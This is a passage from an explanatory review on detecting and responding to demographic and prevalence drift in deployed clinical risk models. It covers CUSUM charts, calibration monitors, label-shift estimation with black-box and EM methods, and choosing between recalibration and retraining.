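Populations often age too slowly for any single month to look unusual. A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, handles this by adding up small deviations:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k).

Here xᵢ is the latest measurement, μ is its normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total Sᵢ falls towards zero while the measurements stay near normal, and grows if they stay high. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a limit h. A mirror-image total detects a fall in the measurements. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) gives half a standard deviation as a common choice for k and four standard deviations for h.

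Suppose patients over 80 normally make up 10% of a clinic's patients each week, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The allowance k is then 0.5 points and the alarm threshold h is 4 points. If the share settles at 11.5%, each week adds 11.5 − 10 − 0.5 = 1 point to the total, which passes 4 in the fifth week. A conventional control chart raises an alarm only when a single value lies more than three standard deviations from the average, so it would not detect this increase until a week's share exceeded 13%.

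Zamzmi and colleagues, a team that includes FDA researchers, simulated a clinic that receives 100 chest X-rays a day. From day 31, between 3% and 5% of the images came from children instead of adults. The CUSUM chart detected the change within a day, but it had raised false alarms before the change. Some of the patients counted as children were as old as 18, and their X-rays looked much like those of adults. In a similar simulation with CT scans taken from the wrong angle, CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. The conventional chart first raised one on day 34, and most later days were within its limits. An operator can speed up detection by lowering CUSUM's k or h, but this causes more false alarms.

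### Performance once outcomes arrive

An operator can directly check whether a model still predicts well only by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and how long those outcomes take to arrive depends on what the model predicts. If it predicts death within 30 days, the operator must wait at least a month to check its predictions for today's patients, and longer if records arrive late.

The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes a system that tracks calibration as outcomes come in, using a dynamic calibration curve and an adaptive window.

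1. When a patient's outcome arrives, the system updates a curve that relates predicted risk to observed frequency, with the most weight on recent patients.
2. It compares the patient's predicted risk with the curve. If the model predicted 20% and the curve stands at 14%, the calibration error is 6 percentage points.
3. It adds this error to a window of recent errors and tries dividing the window into an older and a newer part at many different points.
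4. If the average error in the newer part is higher by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm.
5. It discards the older part. The patients who remain reflect current conditions, so the operator can use them to recalibrate the model.

The window grows while nothing changes, which makes the system more sensitive to small changes, and it shrinks after an alarm. The review also describes a way to detect calibration drift before outcomes arrive, by estimating calibration from summaries of new patients such as their average risk score. This works only while the relationship between the summaries and calibration stays the same.

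An operator who keeps checking an ordinary statistical test will eventually get a false alarm, even if nothing has changed. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a calibration monitor that controls the false-alarm rate under continuous checking. In one experiment, where drift began in part of the data and then spread, the monitor detected it in 96.2% of runs, but after an average delay of 1,919 cases. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a test that sorts patients into fixed risk groups and keeps running sums of expected and observed events in each. After 2,000 patients, the test detected a model with a calibration slope of 0.8, meaning predictions that are too extreme, in 99% of simulations. The operator has to restart the sums every month or quarter, because otherwise years of good calibration can hide a recent decline.

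Outcomes can also mislead an operator who checks only a sample of cases. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital where experts label cases from 90 men and 10 women each month, matching the mix of patients at the time. If the model is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women, the sample shows an error rate of 11%. If women later become 90% of patients, the true error rate rises to 19%, but the sample still shows 11%. The hospital would have seen that its sample needed to change if it had counted its patients by sex.

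### Why a detected shift need not be harmful

A statistically significant shift may be too small to matter. If the share of patients over 65 rises from 62% to 63%, comparing two samples of 4,000 will usually miss it and comparing two samples of 100,000 will almost certainly detect it, but the rise is equally unimportant in both cases. Larger shifts can also be harmless if the model already accounts for the differences between earlier and current patients.

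Dolin and colleagues distinguish testing for data shift from testing for a loss of performance. The first starts from the hypothesis that the data distribution has not changed, P_old = P_new. The second starts from the hypothesis that any loss is tolerable, M_old − M_new ≤ τ, where M is a measure such as accuracy and τ is the largest loss the operator will accept. Choosing τ takes clinical judgement, but the threshold keeps the operator from reacting to trivial differences.

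They argue that tests with stated error rates should replace the occasional manual checks that are common now. They think letting the model learn continuously from new cases is not an adequate substitute, because it needs a steady supply of outcomes, can adjust the model to random fluctuations and leaves auditors without a fixed version to examine. They propose testing first for a shift, then for a drop in performance, and then looking for the groups affected.

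That order makes sense when outcomes are expensive to collect, because the operator can wait for an alarm before collecting them. Following it strictly is riskier, because a data-shift test can miss a change, as the results for small samples of X-rays show, and the operator would then never run the performance test. When outcomes become available anyway, the operator has little reason to wait for an alarm before using them.

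### Small groups and false alarms

Testing performance for each group separately is much harder than testing it for everyone together. If a group makes up 5% of 1,000 patients a month, and 10% of patients have the outcome, the group has 50 patients and five events a month. If the model normally flags four of those five, missing one more lowers its measured sensitivity from 80% to 60%.

The table shows roughly how long an operator would have to wait to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in sensitivity, assuming the original sensitivity is exactly 80%. The false-alarm rate is 5% in the first two rows and 0.25% in the last.

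| Fall in sensitivity | Events needed | All patients (100 events a month) | The 5% group (5 events a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 36 | 11 days | 7 months |
| 80% to 70% | 137 | 6 weeks | 27 months |
| 80% to 70%, with a stricter test | 254 | 11 weeks | 51 months |

So the hospital can see within a month that this group is growing, but may need more than two years to learn that the model now misses 30% of the group's cases instead of 20%. Monitoring calibration is no faster. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system for COVID-19 patients in New York that checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, moving that window forward 500 patients at a time. The hospital's growing group would take 40 months to supply 2,000 patients.

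The stricter test limits false alarms. If a hospital tests 20 groups every month at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it should expect one false alarm a month. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing each group at the 0.25% level (5% divided by 20) brings the overall chance back to about 5% but nearly doubles the number of events needed. Dolin and colleagues point to less strict methods, which limit the proportion of alarms that are false instead of trying to avoid every false alarm.

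Drift can be hard to detect even when it affects a fairly large group. *KAISEN* used a CUSUM chart to track a fairness gap between commercially insured patients and the about 30% of patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. No alarm threshold detected the artificial drift in every run. Adapting the threshold to the gap's normal variation made detection worse where the gap was noisiest, because it set the highest threshold where the drift was already hardest to see.

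These difficulties help explain why hospitals usually monitor the whole population, as Davis and colleagues did in their simulation of model maintenance. An operator who wants to protect small groups can choose a few to monitor in advance, pool data from several hospitals, or accept more false alarms for the groups at most risk. Labelling more cases from a small group helps when too few of them have labels, but not when the group has too few patients.

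### Finding out what changed

An alarm rarely shows what caused it. Zamzmi and colleagues added children's X-rays themselves, but they warn against concluding that their chart had detected a change in age. Those X-rays came from a different dataset, so the chart may have responded to a different site or a different way of taking X-rays.

Changes in record-keeping are especially easy to mistake for changes in patients. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) examined the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. Without using any model's results, they found that the years fell into two clusters, which matched changes in how well models predicted death in hospital. The main difference between the clusters came from the switch from one international system of diagnosis codes, ICD-9, to its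 successor, ICD-10, even though the researchers had grouped the codes into broad chapters to soften the effect of the switch.

When a model's average prediction changes, an operator can ask which groups account for the change. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree to divide cases into groups, such as applicants in work and, among those, applicants on low incomes. The method replaces each group's old share with its new one, in every possible combination with the other groups, and averages the effect on the prediction. It also reports how much of the change remains unexplained. A bank can learn from this that its approval rate rose because fewer working applicants had low incomes, but not whether the approvals were right.

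SHIFT, a method that Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, introduced, starts from lost performance instead. It first asks whether any sufficiently large group has lost more performance than the operator will tolerate. The operator sets both limits beforehand, for instance a group of at least 5% of cases and a rise in error of more than five percentage points. For each group, the method splits the change in error into two parts:

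change in error = [e₀(new cases) − e₀(old cases)] + [e₁(new cases) − e₀(new cases)].

Here e₀ is the error expected if outcomes still depended on people's features as they used to, and e₁ is the error under the present relationship. Suppose a group's error rises from 10% to 18%, and its current members would have had an error of 13% under the old relationship. Then three points of the rise come from a change in who belongs to the group, and five from a change in outcomes for people with the same features.

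SHIFT uses one part of the data to find the group that appears worst affected and another part to test that group, to avoid picking out one that looks worse only by chance. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each population, SHIFT detected outcome changes confined to a small group in 56% of runs, compared with 6% for maximum mean discrepancy. It detected feature changes confined to a small group in 94% of runs, compared with 46%. A hospital with 1,000 patients a month would need eight months to collect outcomes for 8,000 cases.

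If a group fails the test, SHIFT checks whether a change in one or a few variables is enough to explain the loss. It keeps every explanation that the data cannot rule out, so the list may be long when there is little data. Someone who knows the system still has to investigate those explanations.

Singh and colleagues tested their method, SHIFT, on a model that predicts who has public health insurance. They built the model on census data from Nebraska and applied it to Louisiana, where average accuracy fell by 13.7%. In a group that made up half of the Louisiana data, a change in outcomes lowered accuracy by 19.4%. SHIFT identified demographic variables as a possible explanation. Updating the model only for that group, and only for those variables, raised its overall discrimination (how well it separates people with public insurance from those without) from 0.69 to 0.75. Retraining the model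 for everyone raised discrimination to 0.73 and made predictions worse for some other people.

The researchers also applied SHIFT to a model of hospital readmission that was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average and by 15.4% in a group that made up about 42% of the new patients. SHIFT pointed to one variable, the number of earlier emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted it from their records in different ways. After they corrected this, the loss that had seemed to come from a different mix of patients was no longer statistically significant.

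## Can the new population be estimated before outcomes are known?

An operator can sometimes estimate the new prevalence of an outcome from the model's predictions alone, weeks or months before the outcomes are known. The standard methods assume label shift, meaning that the prevalence may change but the distribution of model inputs among people with the same outcome does not. Demographic change usually violates this assumption. The estimate can then be wrong by a factor of two, and the error may not be detectable from the predictions.

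### From alarm rate to prevalence

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a hypothetical example of a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Developers train it in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January it flags 5% of patients. The true rate is probably not 5%, because the model flags some healthy patients and misses some ill ones.

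Let p be the current prevalence, TPR the model's sensitivity and FPR its false-positive rate. Everyone the model flags is either a true case or a false alarm, so

alarm rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

The operator can count the alarms and can measure TPR and FPR on older cases with known outcomes. Under label shift those two rates still hold, which leaves p as the only unknown:

p = (alarm rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

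If a model with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 used to flag 17% of patients, the prevalence was (0.17 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 10%. If it now flags 24%, the prevalence has risen to (0.24 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 20%. The alarm rate rose by less than half while the disease became twice as common, because many of the original alarms were false.

With more than two outcomes, such as pneumonia, another lung disease and neither, there is one equation for each possible prediction. The confusion matrix C lists, for people with each true outcome, how often the model makes each prediction. Then

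prediction rates = C × prevalences, so prevalences = C⁻¹ × prediction rates.

Lipton and colleagues call this black-box shift estimation, because it uses nothing from the model except its predictions. They later learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in the 1960s. The method requires label shift and two other conditions. Every outcome in the new population must also occur in the old data, so the method doesn't work if a new disease appears. The matrix must also have an inverse, which for a yes-or-no model means only that TPR and FPR differ. The model does not have to be calibrated or even very accurate, because the formula corrects for its measured errors.

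A poor model makes the estimate noisier, because the formula divides any chance error in the alarm rate by TPR − FPR, which is smaller for such a model. In the example, this difference is 0.7, so if the hospital counts alarms among 1,000 new patients, the margin of error around the 20% estimate is about 4 percentage points. With a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.3, the difference would be 0.2 and the margin about 15 points. Errors in the measured TPR and FPR add further uncertainty.

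### Correcting each person's risk

A new prevalence also changes what a given set of symptoms means for one patient. The correction is simplest in odds, which are the risk divided by one minus the risk. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of having the disease are the odds in the population multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which compares how common the patient's features are among people with and without the disease. Label shift leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, so

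new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds).

When prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, its odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.43, which become 0.96, or a risk of about 49%. Every patient's odds grow by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same, but more of them cross a fixed threshold. If a hospital acts at a predicted risk of 20%, it will now act on everyone whose original prediction was at least 10%.

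This correction assumes that the original 30% was right, and even then it can miss more cases of an outcome that has become rarer. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) applied it to image classifiers after extreme changes in the mix of classes. Accuracy rose slightly, but the share of each class that the classifier recognised, averaged across classes, fell by a significant margin because it missed more members of the rare classes. Under milder changes, accuracy hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current ways of adapting classifiers to a new prevalence do not reliably improve them.

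### Expectation–maximisation

Counting alarms loses information, since a predicted risk of 90% and one of 25% may both count as one alarm. In 2002 Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a method that uses the predicted risks themselves. It applies a general statistical technique, expectation–maximisation (EM), as follows.

1. Start with the old prevalence as the estimate of the new one.
2. Correct every new patient's original risk by the ratio of prevalence odds, using the current estimate.
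3. Average the corrected risks. This average is the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the model in the example gives only two risks, both calibrated at the old prevalence: 47% for patients it flags and 2.4% for the rest. It now flags 24% of patients. The average risk is 0.24 × 47% + 0.76 × 2.4% ≈ 13%, so the first pass raises the estimate from 10% to 13%. Correcting the risks for a prevalence of 13% gives an average of 16%, and the next passes give 17% and 18%. The estimate settles at 20%, the same answer as black-box estimation.

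EM needs calibrated inputs because it averages the predicted risks and assumes they are accurate. Suppose the model predicts a 60% risk for flagged patients when the true figure is 47%, and nothing in the population has changed. EM treats the excess as a rise in prevalence and estimates about 15% instead of 10%. Black-box estimation would still give 10%, because it uses only the number of alarms. With several outcomes, EM needs every predicted probability to be calibrated, not just the highest one.

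Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They changed the proportions of the classes in the test images and measured the squared error in the estimated ratio of each class's new share to its old one. The table gives their results for the most extreme shifts, with 4,000 labelled images used for calibration and for measuring the confusion matrix.

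| Method | Error without calibration (× 1,000) | Error after calibration (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting predictions | 49.6 | not tested |
| Confusion matrix, with a penalty that damps noise | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| EM | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| LEIP | 9.4 | 1.0 |

Calibration reduced EM's error tenfold but made no useful difference to the confusion-matrix method. Zhang and colleagues' own method, LEIP, counts the classes among the images the classifier is most confident about, then works through the rest in order of confidence, correcting each prediction by the current count before adding it. LEIP needs only the top prediction to be right after correction. With either of the two best calibration methods, it was more accurate than EM at every tabulated level of shift. An operator without enough recent labelled cases to calibrate a model is still better off with the confusion-matrix method.

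### Following a prevalence that keeps moving

Influenza rises and falls every winter, so a hospital may want a running estimate of the share of its patients who have it. The hospital can apply the alarm-rate formula to the latest week or month of data. A short window follows changes quickly but gives a noisy estimate. With 100 patients a week, a one-week estimate of 20% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

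Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, also update the model as prevalence changes, without waiting for new outcomes. In each round, their method estimates current prevalence by black-box estimation, always using the original model. It then measures the current model's error on old labelled cases separately for each outcome, weights each error by that outcome's estimated share today, and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the total. The best size of adjustment depends on how fast prevalence is changing, which isn't known in advance, so the method runs versions with different adjustment sizes and combines them.

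Bai and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse this approach does, on average, than choosing the best model for each round in hindsight. The limit is proportional to the cube root of the average movement in prevalence per round, so if prevalence moves an eighth as fast, the limit halves. Slow change is therefore easier to follow, provided it is label shift.

Newer methods mostly deal with noise. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, add a starting assumption about the class shares to EM and use the data to decide how much weight to give it. Their streaming version replaces the average over all cases with a running average, so the work per update does not grow as cases accumulate. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, photograph collections with many more classes than CIFAR-10, the ordinary version reduced a standard measure of error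 in the estimated shares by up to 40% compared with earlier methods, and the streaming version reduced it by up to 12%. Faster convergence made the estimates less precise.

Han, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning*, use streaming EM with CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. Nobody knows how common each class was in CLIP's training data, so they assume all were equally common. They keep early estimates close to a prior and give the incoming images more weight as more arrive. Across 14 datasets, this classified images more accurately than earlier streaming methods for CLIP. But the images arrived in random order from a fixed mix of classes, so the experiments did not test how well the method follows a changing mix.

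Black-box estimation gives a single figure with no indication of its uncertainty. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) estimates the prevalences and the confusion matrix together and gives a range for each prevalence. The method also lets similar classes, such as cars and buses, share information. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the summed error in the class shares from 1.62 for black-box estimation to 0.22 and raised accuracy after correction from 69% to 78%. At least one figure in the comparison is wrong, because EM is listed with an error of 2.10, and two sets of shares that each add up to 1 cannot differ by more than 2. For a model with a yes-or-no outcome, which has no similar classes, the main benefit would be the range.

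In the CIFAR and ImageNet experiments, the researchers changed only how many images they drew from each class. Label shift therefore held by design, and the results provide little evidence of how the methods perform when it does not hold.

### Why demographic change breaks the assumption

People with the same outcome can look different from one group to another. If a population consists of groups A and B, the features of people with outcome Y are a blend:

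P(X | Y) = P(A | Y) × P(X | Y, A) + P(B | Y) × P(X | Y, B).

Label shift requires the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(X | Y), to stay fixed. This distribution is a blend of groups A and B, weighted by P(A | Y) and P(B | Y). Under mixture shift those weights change, so the blend changes too, unless the groups look alike to the model.

Suppose the earlier model, with a sensitivity of 0.8, serves younger and older patients. Its sensitivity is the same in both groups, and 10% of each group has the disease. Among patients without the disease, it flags 8% of the younger ones and 28% of the older ones, who have more illnesses with similar signs. When a tenth of patients are older, the overall false-positive rate is 10% and the alarm rate is 17%, as before. If older patients grow to 49% of the population, the false-positive rate rises to about 17.8% and the alarm rate to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9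 × 0.178 = 24%.

The operator, who still assumes a false-positive rate of 10%, puts 24% into the formula and concludes that prevalence has doubled to 20%, when it is still 10%. EM produces the same error if it uses the same alarms.

| | Prevalence has doubled | Only the group mix has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 17.8% |
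| Alarm rate | 24% | 24% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 33% |

Acting on the wrong estimate makes matters worse. The operator multiplies everyone's odds by 2.25 and tells a patient with a 30% risk that it is 49%, although the disease is no more common in either group than before. More healthy patients cross the alarm threshold, and two in three alarms were already false.

Lipton and colleagues recommend the label shift assumption for problems in which the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. In many risk models, the features help cause the outcome instead, as age and diabetes contribute to the deaths that a surgical score predicts. When such a population ages, the features change first. EM's estimate of prevalence rises whenever the average predicted risk is higher than the prevalence it starts from. EuroSCORE's average prediction rose while the death rate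 fell, so EM would have estimated that deaths were becoming more common.

### Estimating prevalence within groups

One fix is to treat each combination of group and outcome as its own class. The operator then assumes only that new patients in each class, such as older patients with the disease, resemble past patients in the same class. The mix of groups and the prevalence of the disease within each group can both change without violating this assumption.

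If the hospital records age, it can apply the alarm-rate formula to each group separately. The model flags 15.2% of younger patients, which gives a prevalence of (0.152 − 0.08) / 0.72 = 10%. It flags 33.2% of older patients, which gives (0.332 − 0.28) / 0.52 = 10%, so the false doubling disappears. This method requires enough labelled cases to measure sensitivity and the false-positive rate in each group, and its estimates are less precise. With 1,000 new patients in all, the margin of error is about 4 points for the younger group and 8 for the older one.

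If the operator has no record of the group, it must estimate the shares of four classes, and a yes-or-no alarm gives too few equations to solve for them. The operator then needs a model with at least four different predictions that separate the four classes.

In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) generalise this repair. They assume that the outcome and a few features shift together, while the distribution of the other features stays the same among people with the same outcome and the same values of the shifting features. They call this sparse joint shift. Their method, SEES, can be used without knowing which features have shifted. It searches for a small set of features whose change, together with a change in the outcome, would best reproduce the new data. This can work only if the remaining features differ enough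 between outcomes, and it can fail if more than half of the features may shift.

One simulation modeled a COVID-19 variant that is more dangerous for older people. The share of people testing positive rose from 40% in both age groups to 50% among younger people and 80% among older people. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated a change of 16.7 points without any new test results and correctly identified age as the shifted feature. Black-box estimation gave 26.3 points, and a method that assumes people with the same features still have the same risk gave 1.6.

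Chen and colleagues also tested SEES on real differences, using employment and income data from different states and insurance data from different years. The version for continuous features was typically off by 2.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points when estimating the change in accuracy, compared with 5.2, 3.0 and 2.1 for black-box estimation. The gain was much smaller than in the simulation, which the researchers had built to fit their assumption. Under pure label shift, SEES was slightly worse than black-box estimation, and its error often grew as more features shifted. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (Tasche, 2023) identifies problems that might affect the original estimators and suggests ways to avoid them.

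### Estimating the group mix

Another repair is to estimate the groups' new shares and assume that each group is unchanged internally, including its prevalence. Under this mixture shift assumption, the new prevalence is the sum of each group's new share multiplied by its old prevalence. In the example, the new prevalence is 0.51 × 10% + 0.49 × 10% = 10%. The expected alarm rate is 0.51 × 15.2% + 0.49 × 33.2% = 24%, so the new mix accounts for the whole rise in the alarm rate.

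A hospital that records age can count the patients in each age group, but many operators have no record of race or another characteristic they want to check. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) uses quantification, which estimates how common a group is without trying to classify each person correctly. The formula and EM both work as they do for prevalence, except that the classifier predicts group membership. The operator needs a small auxiliary set of people whose group is known, perhaps from a voluntary survey.

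Fabris and colleagues use the estimated shares to measure how often a model accepts, or flags, members of each group:

1. Run the deployed model on the auxiliary set and divide it into people the model flags and people it doesn't.
2. Fit one estimator of the group's share to the flagged people and another to the rest.
3. Apply each estimator to the corresponding part of the served population.
4. Work out how many of the group's members the model flags.

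Suppose the model flags 240 of 1,000 patients, and the estimated share of older patients is 67.6% among those flagged and 43.0% among the others. Then about 162 older patients are flagged and 327 are not, so the model flags about 33% of older patients (162 of 489). This estimate doesn't require identifying which individual patients are older.

The researchers tested this on income data from a US census survey (Adult), records of criminal defendants in Florida (COMPAS) and data on customers of a Taiwanese bank (CreditCard). They varied a group's share of the accepted or rejected people from 0 to 100% and estimated the gap between two groups' acceptance rates.

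| Dataset and groups | Average error, counting predicted groups | Average error, EM | EM estimates within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 38 points | 6 points | 85% |
| COMPAS, by race | 54 points | 17 points | 39% |
| CreditCard, by sex | 35 points | 19 points | 33% |

EM was much better than counting, but errors of 17 or 19 points are too large for most fairness audits. Group membership is easier to predict in the Adult data, where the group is sex, than in the other two datasets. The shifts were also far larger than most operators will see. When the shares did not change, averaging the predicted group probabilities without correction was off by only 1 to 3 points, while EM was off by 3 to 14. Correcting for a shift that has not happened therefore reduces accuracy.

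The auxiliary set can be unrepresentative. Fabris and colleagues cite a field study in which 28% of patients were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race, and Black patients were less comfortable than White patients. The method also fails if a group's characteristics change. For instance, if illness becomes more common among the young, a classifier that infers age from medical records may count some of them as old.

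### What can reveal a wrong estimate

Some failures of the label-shift assumption show up in the model's predictions. If the assumption holds, the alarm rate must lie between the false-positive rate and the sensitivity. If the example model flags 9% of patients, the formula gives a prevalence of −1.4%. A small negative figure can be due to chance, but a large one means the assumption is wrong.

An operator can also repeat the estimate at another threshold. Suppose that at a higher threshold the model has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 2%. If prevalence has doubled to 20%, the model should flag 11.6% of patients there. If it still flags 6.8%, the estimated prevalence at that threshold is 10%, which contradicts the first estimate of 20%. This happens when the older patients' extra false alarms all have scores between the two thresholds. If enough of them score above the higher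 threshold too, both thresholds can give the same wrong estimate.

Comparing alarm rates within each group is a stronger check. In the example, the two groups' rates stay at 15.2% and 33.2% when only the mix changes. If prevalence doubled in both groups instead, the rates would rise to 22.4% and 38.4%. The check works only for groups the hospital records, and an unrecorded difference, such as where patients come from, could still make the result misleading.

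Two-sample drift tests cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the data change under both. Lipton and colleagues show that a change in prediction rates proves a change in prevalence, but only if label shift holds. In the ageing example, their test would indicate a change in prevalence that had not occurred.

Checks of this kind cannot detect a change in outcomes if the distribution of features stays the same, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the new outcomes could then be anything. Something close to this happened with heart surgery patients aged 80 and over, whose average predicted risk barely changed while their death rate halved. Estimating prevalence separately for each age group would not have revealed the fall.

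A few labelled cases can distinguish between explanations when thousands of unlabelled cases cannot. Among 30 randomly chosen patients with alarms, doctors should find about 20 true cases if prevalence has doubled and about 10 if only the group mix has changed. Checking for missed cases takes several hundred examinations, because about 5% of patients without alarms would have the disease under one explanation and 3% under the other. Doctors can do these checks immediately for pneumonia, because a patient already has it or doesn't. For a model that predicts death within 30 days, the hospital has to wait for the outcomes.

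## How should a model be updated for a changed population?

Operators should usually choose the smallest update that removes the error, because a larger one has to estimate more from what are often few recent cases. But a small correction fitted to everyone can produce a model that is wrong for every group even though it is right on average. Any update also relies on recorded outcomes, which doctors or officials may have influenced by acting on the model's earlier predictions.

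### From a small correction to a new model

Recalibration usually works with log odds. If a model predicts a risk p, let z = ln(p / (1 − p)). The main options, from least to most invasive, are:

| Update | Formula | What the operator has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | z_new = z | Nothing |
| Correct the intercept | z_new = a + z | One number |
| Correct the intercept and slope | z_new = a + b × z | Two numbers |
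| Recalibrate flexibly | z_new = s(z) | The shape of a curve, s |
| Reweight the old data and refit | weight = new group share / old group share | Each group's new share, then every coefficient |
| Retrain on new data | a new model | Every coefficient or parameter |

Keeping the model unchanged is sometimes best. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports simulations in which, when the event rate stayed constant, every kind of updating left the model worse calibrated than no updating, presumably because each update fitted some noise. When the rate drifted, the calibration intercept of the model that was never updated moved further from its ideal value at each step, but its calibration slope stayed within 0.02 of 1. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue that an operator should find out why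 a model is miscalibrated before correcting it. For example, a readmission model that seemed to fail at a safety-net hospital needed a correction to how the hospital counted emergency visits.

A new intercept is enough when the model gets relative risks right and only the average risk wrong. Adding a to everyone's log odds multiplies their odds by eᵃ. The correction for a new prevalence under label shift has the same form, but here the operator estimates a from observed outcomes. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) applies this update to a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent rather than clinically important. The model's developers used data from 409 patients in ordinary clinical care, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. Among 278 men from a screening programme, 49% had indolent cancer, and the model's predictions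 were far too low. The intercept had to rise by 2.58, which multiplies the odds by about 13. The change in prevalence alone would suggest a factor of about 4, so a correction that assumed label shift would have been much too small.

The calibration slope in the screened men was 1.01, so nothing else needed correcting. When the researchers re-estimated all seven coefficients anyway, discrimination stayed at 0.75, but the expected calibration slope in new patients fell to 0.86, meaning the predictions had become too extreme. With only the first 100 men, the expected slope fell to 0.76. The slope fell because the model was overfitted, with coefficients that partly described chance features of the men in the sample.

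Another of their examples needed a change of slope but not of intercept. A model that predicted death within six months of a brain injury was developed with data from drug trials in which 24% of patients died. In a later survey of patients, 34% died, but the average prediction was still right because the patients' recorded features accounted for the higher death rate. But the slope was 1.25, so low predicted risks should have been lower and high ones higher. An operator who reacted only to the rise in deaths would have raised everyone's predicted risk unnecessarily.

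Estimating the slope as well as the intercept is not always worthwhile. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, correcting both generally worked better than correcting the intercept alone. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* updated its models for COVID-19 patients when the average calibration error exceeded 3 percentage points, and correcting the intercept alone worked almost as well as correcting both.

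Flexible recalibration helps when no straight line fits the error, such as when a model is accurate for low and high risks but overestimates those in the middle. The simplest version sorts cases into bands of predicted risk and replaces each prediction with the observed rate in its band. With 1,000 recent cases in ten equal bands, each band has 100 cases, and an observed rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Smooth curves make better use of the data but can still fit noise.

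Reweighting corrects the training data instead of the predictions, and needs no new outcomes. Suppose a group made up 5% of 10,000 old records and is now 20% of the served population. Each of its 500 members gets a weight of 20 / 5 = 4, and everyone else gets 80 / 95 = 0.84. The operator then refits the model to the weighted records. This assumes mixture shift, so each group's old records must still describe it. It also makes the model depend on fewer people, as the effective sample size shows:

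effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Here the 10,000 records carry about as much information as 6,800 equally weighted ones. If the group had supplied only 50 records, each would get a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would be about 1,200. If it had supplied none, weighting could not help. Motta, Li and colleagues also warn in *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness* that methods that weight individual records are more prone to overfitting.

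Retraining is necessary when the links between features and outcomes have changed in ways that recalibration cannot correct. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports a six-year simulation in which retraining every six months raised average discrimination from 0.875 to 0.893. Retraining every three months did no better, at 0.892. Davis and colleagues point out that retraining only on recent cases discards what the old model had learned and may do no better than recalibration.

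There are compromises between recalibrating and starting again. Feng, in *Updating risk prediction models*, describes a partial revision that keeps the old prediction and adds corrections for a few variables:

z_new = a + b × z + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

If the operator doesn't know which variables need correcting, a penalty on large values of c can keep most of the corrections at or near zero. For a neural network, the operator can retrain only the last layer, or retrain every layer starting from the old parameters.

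### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

Trying several updates and keeping the one that fits best favours the most complicated, because it can always fit the sample more closely. Vergouwe and colleagues' procedure makes the complicated update prove its worth:

1. Test whether re-estimating every coefficient fits significantly better than the original model. If not, keep the original.
2. Test whether it fits significantly better than a new intercept. If not, correct only the intercept.
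3. Test whether it fits significantly better than a new intercept and slope. If not, correct those two. Otherwise, re-estimate everything.

For the screened men, the result was highly significant at the first step but not at the second (p = 0.40), so the procedure selected the new intercept. For the brain injury patients, it selected a complete revision when all 822 were included, but in small samples it usually selected the original model or a recalibration.

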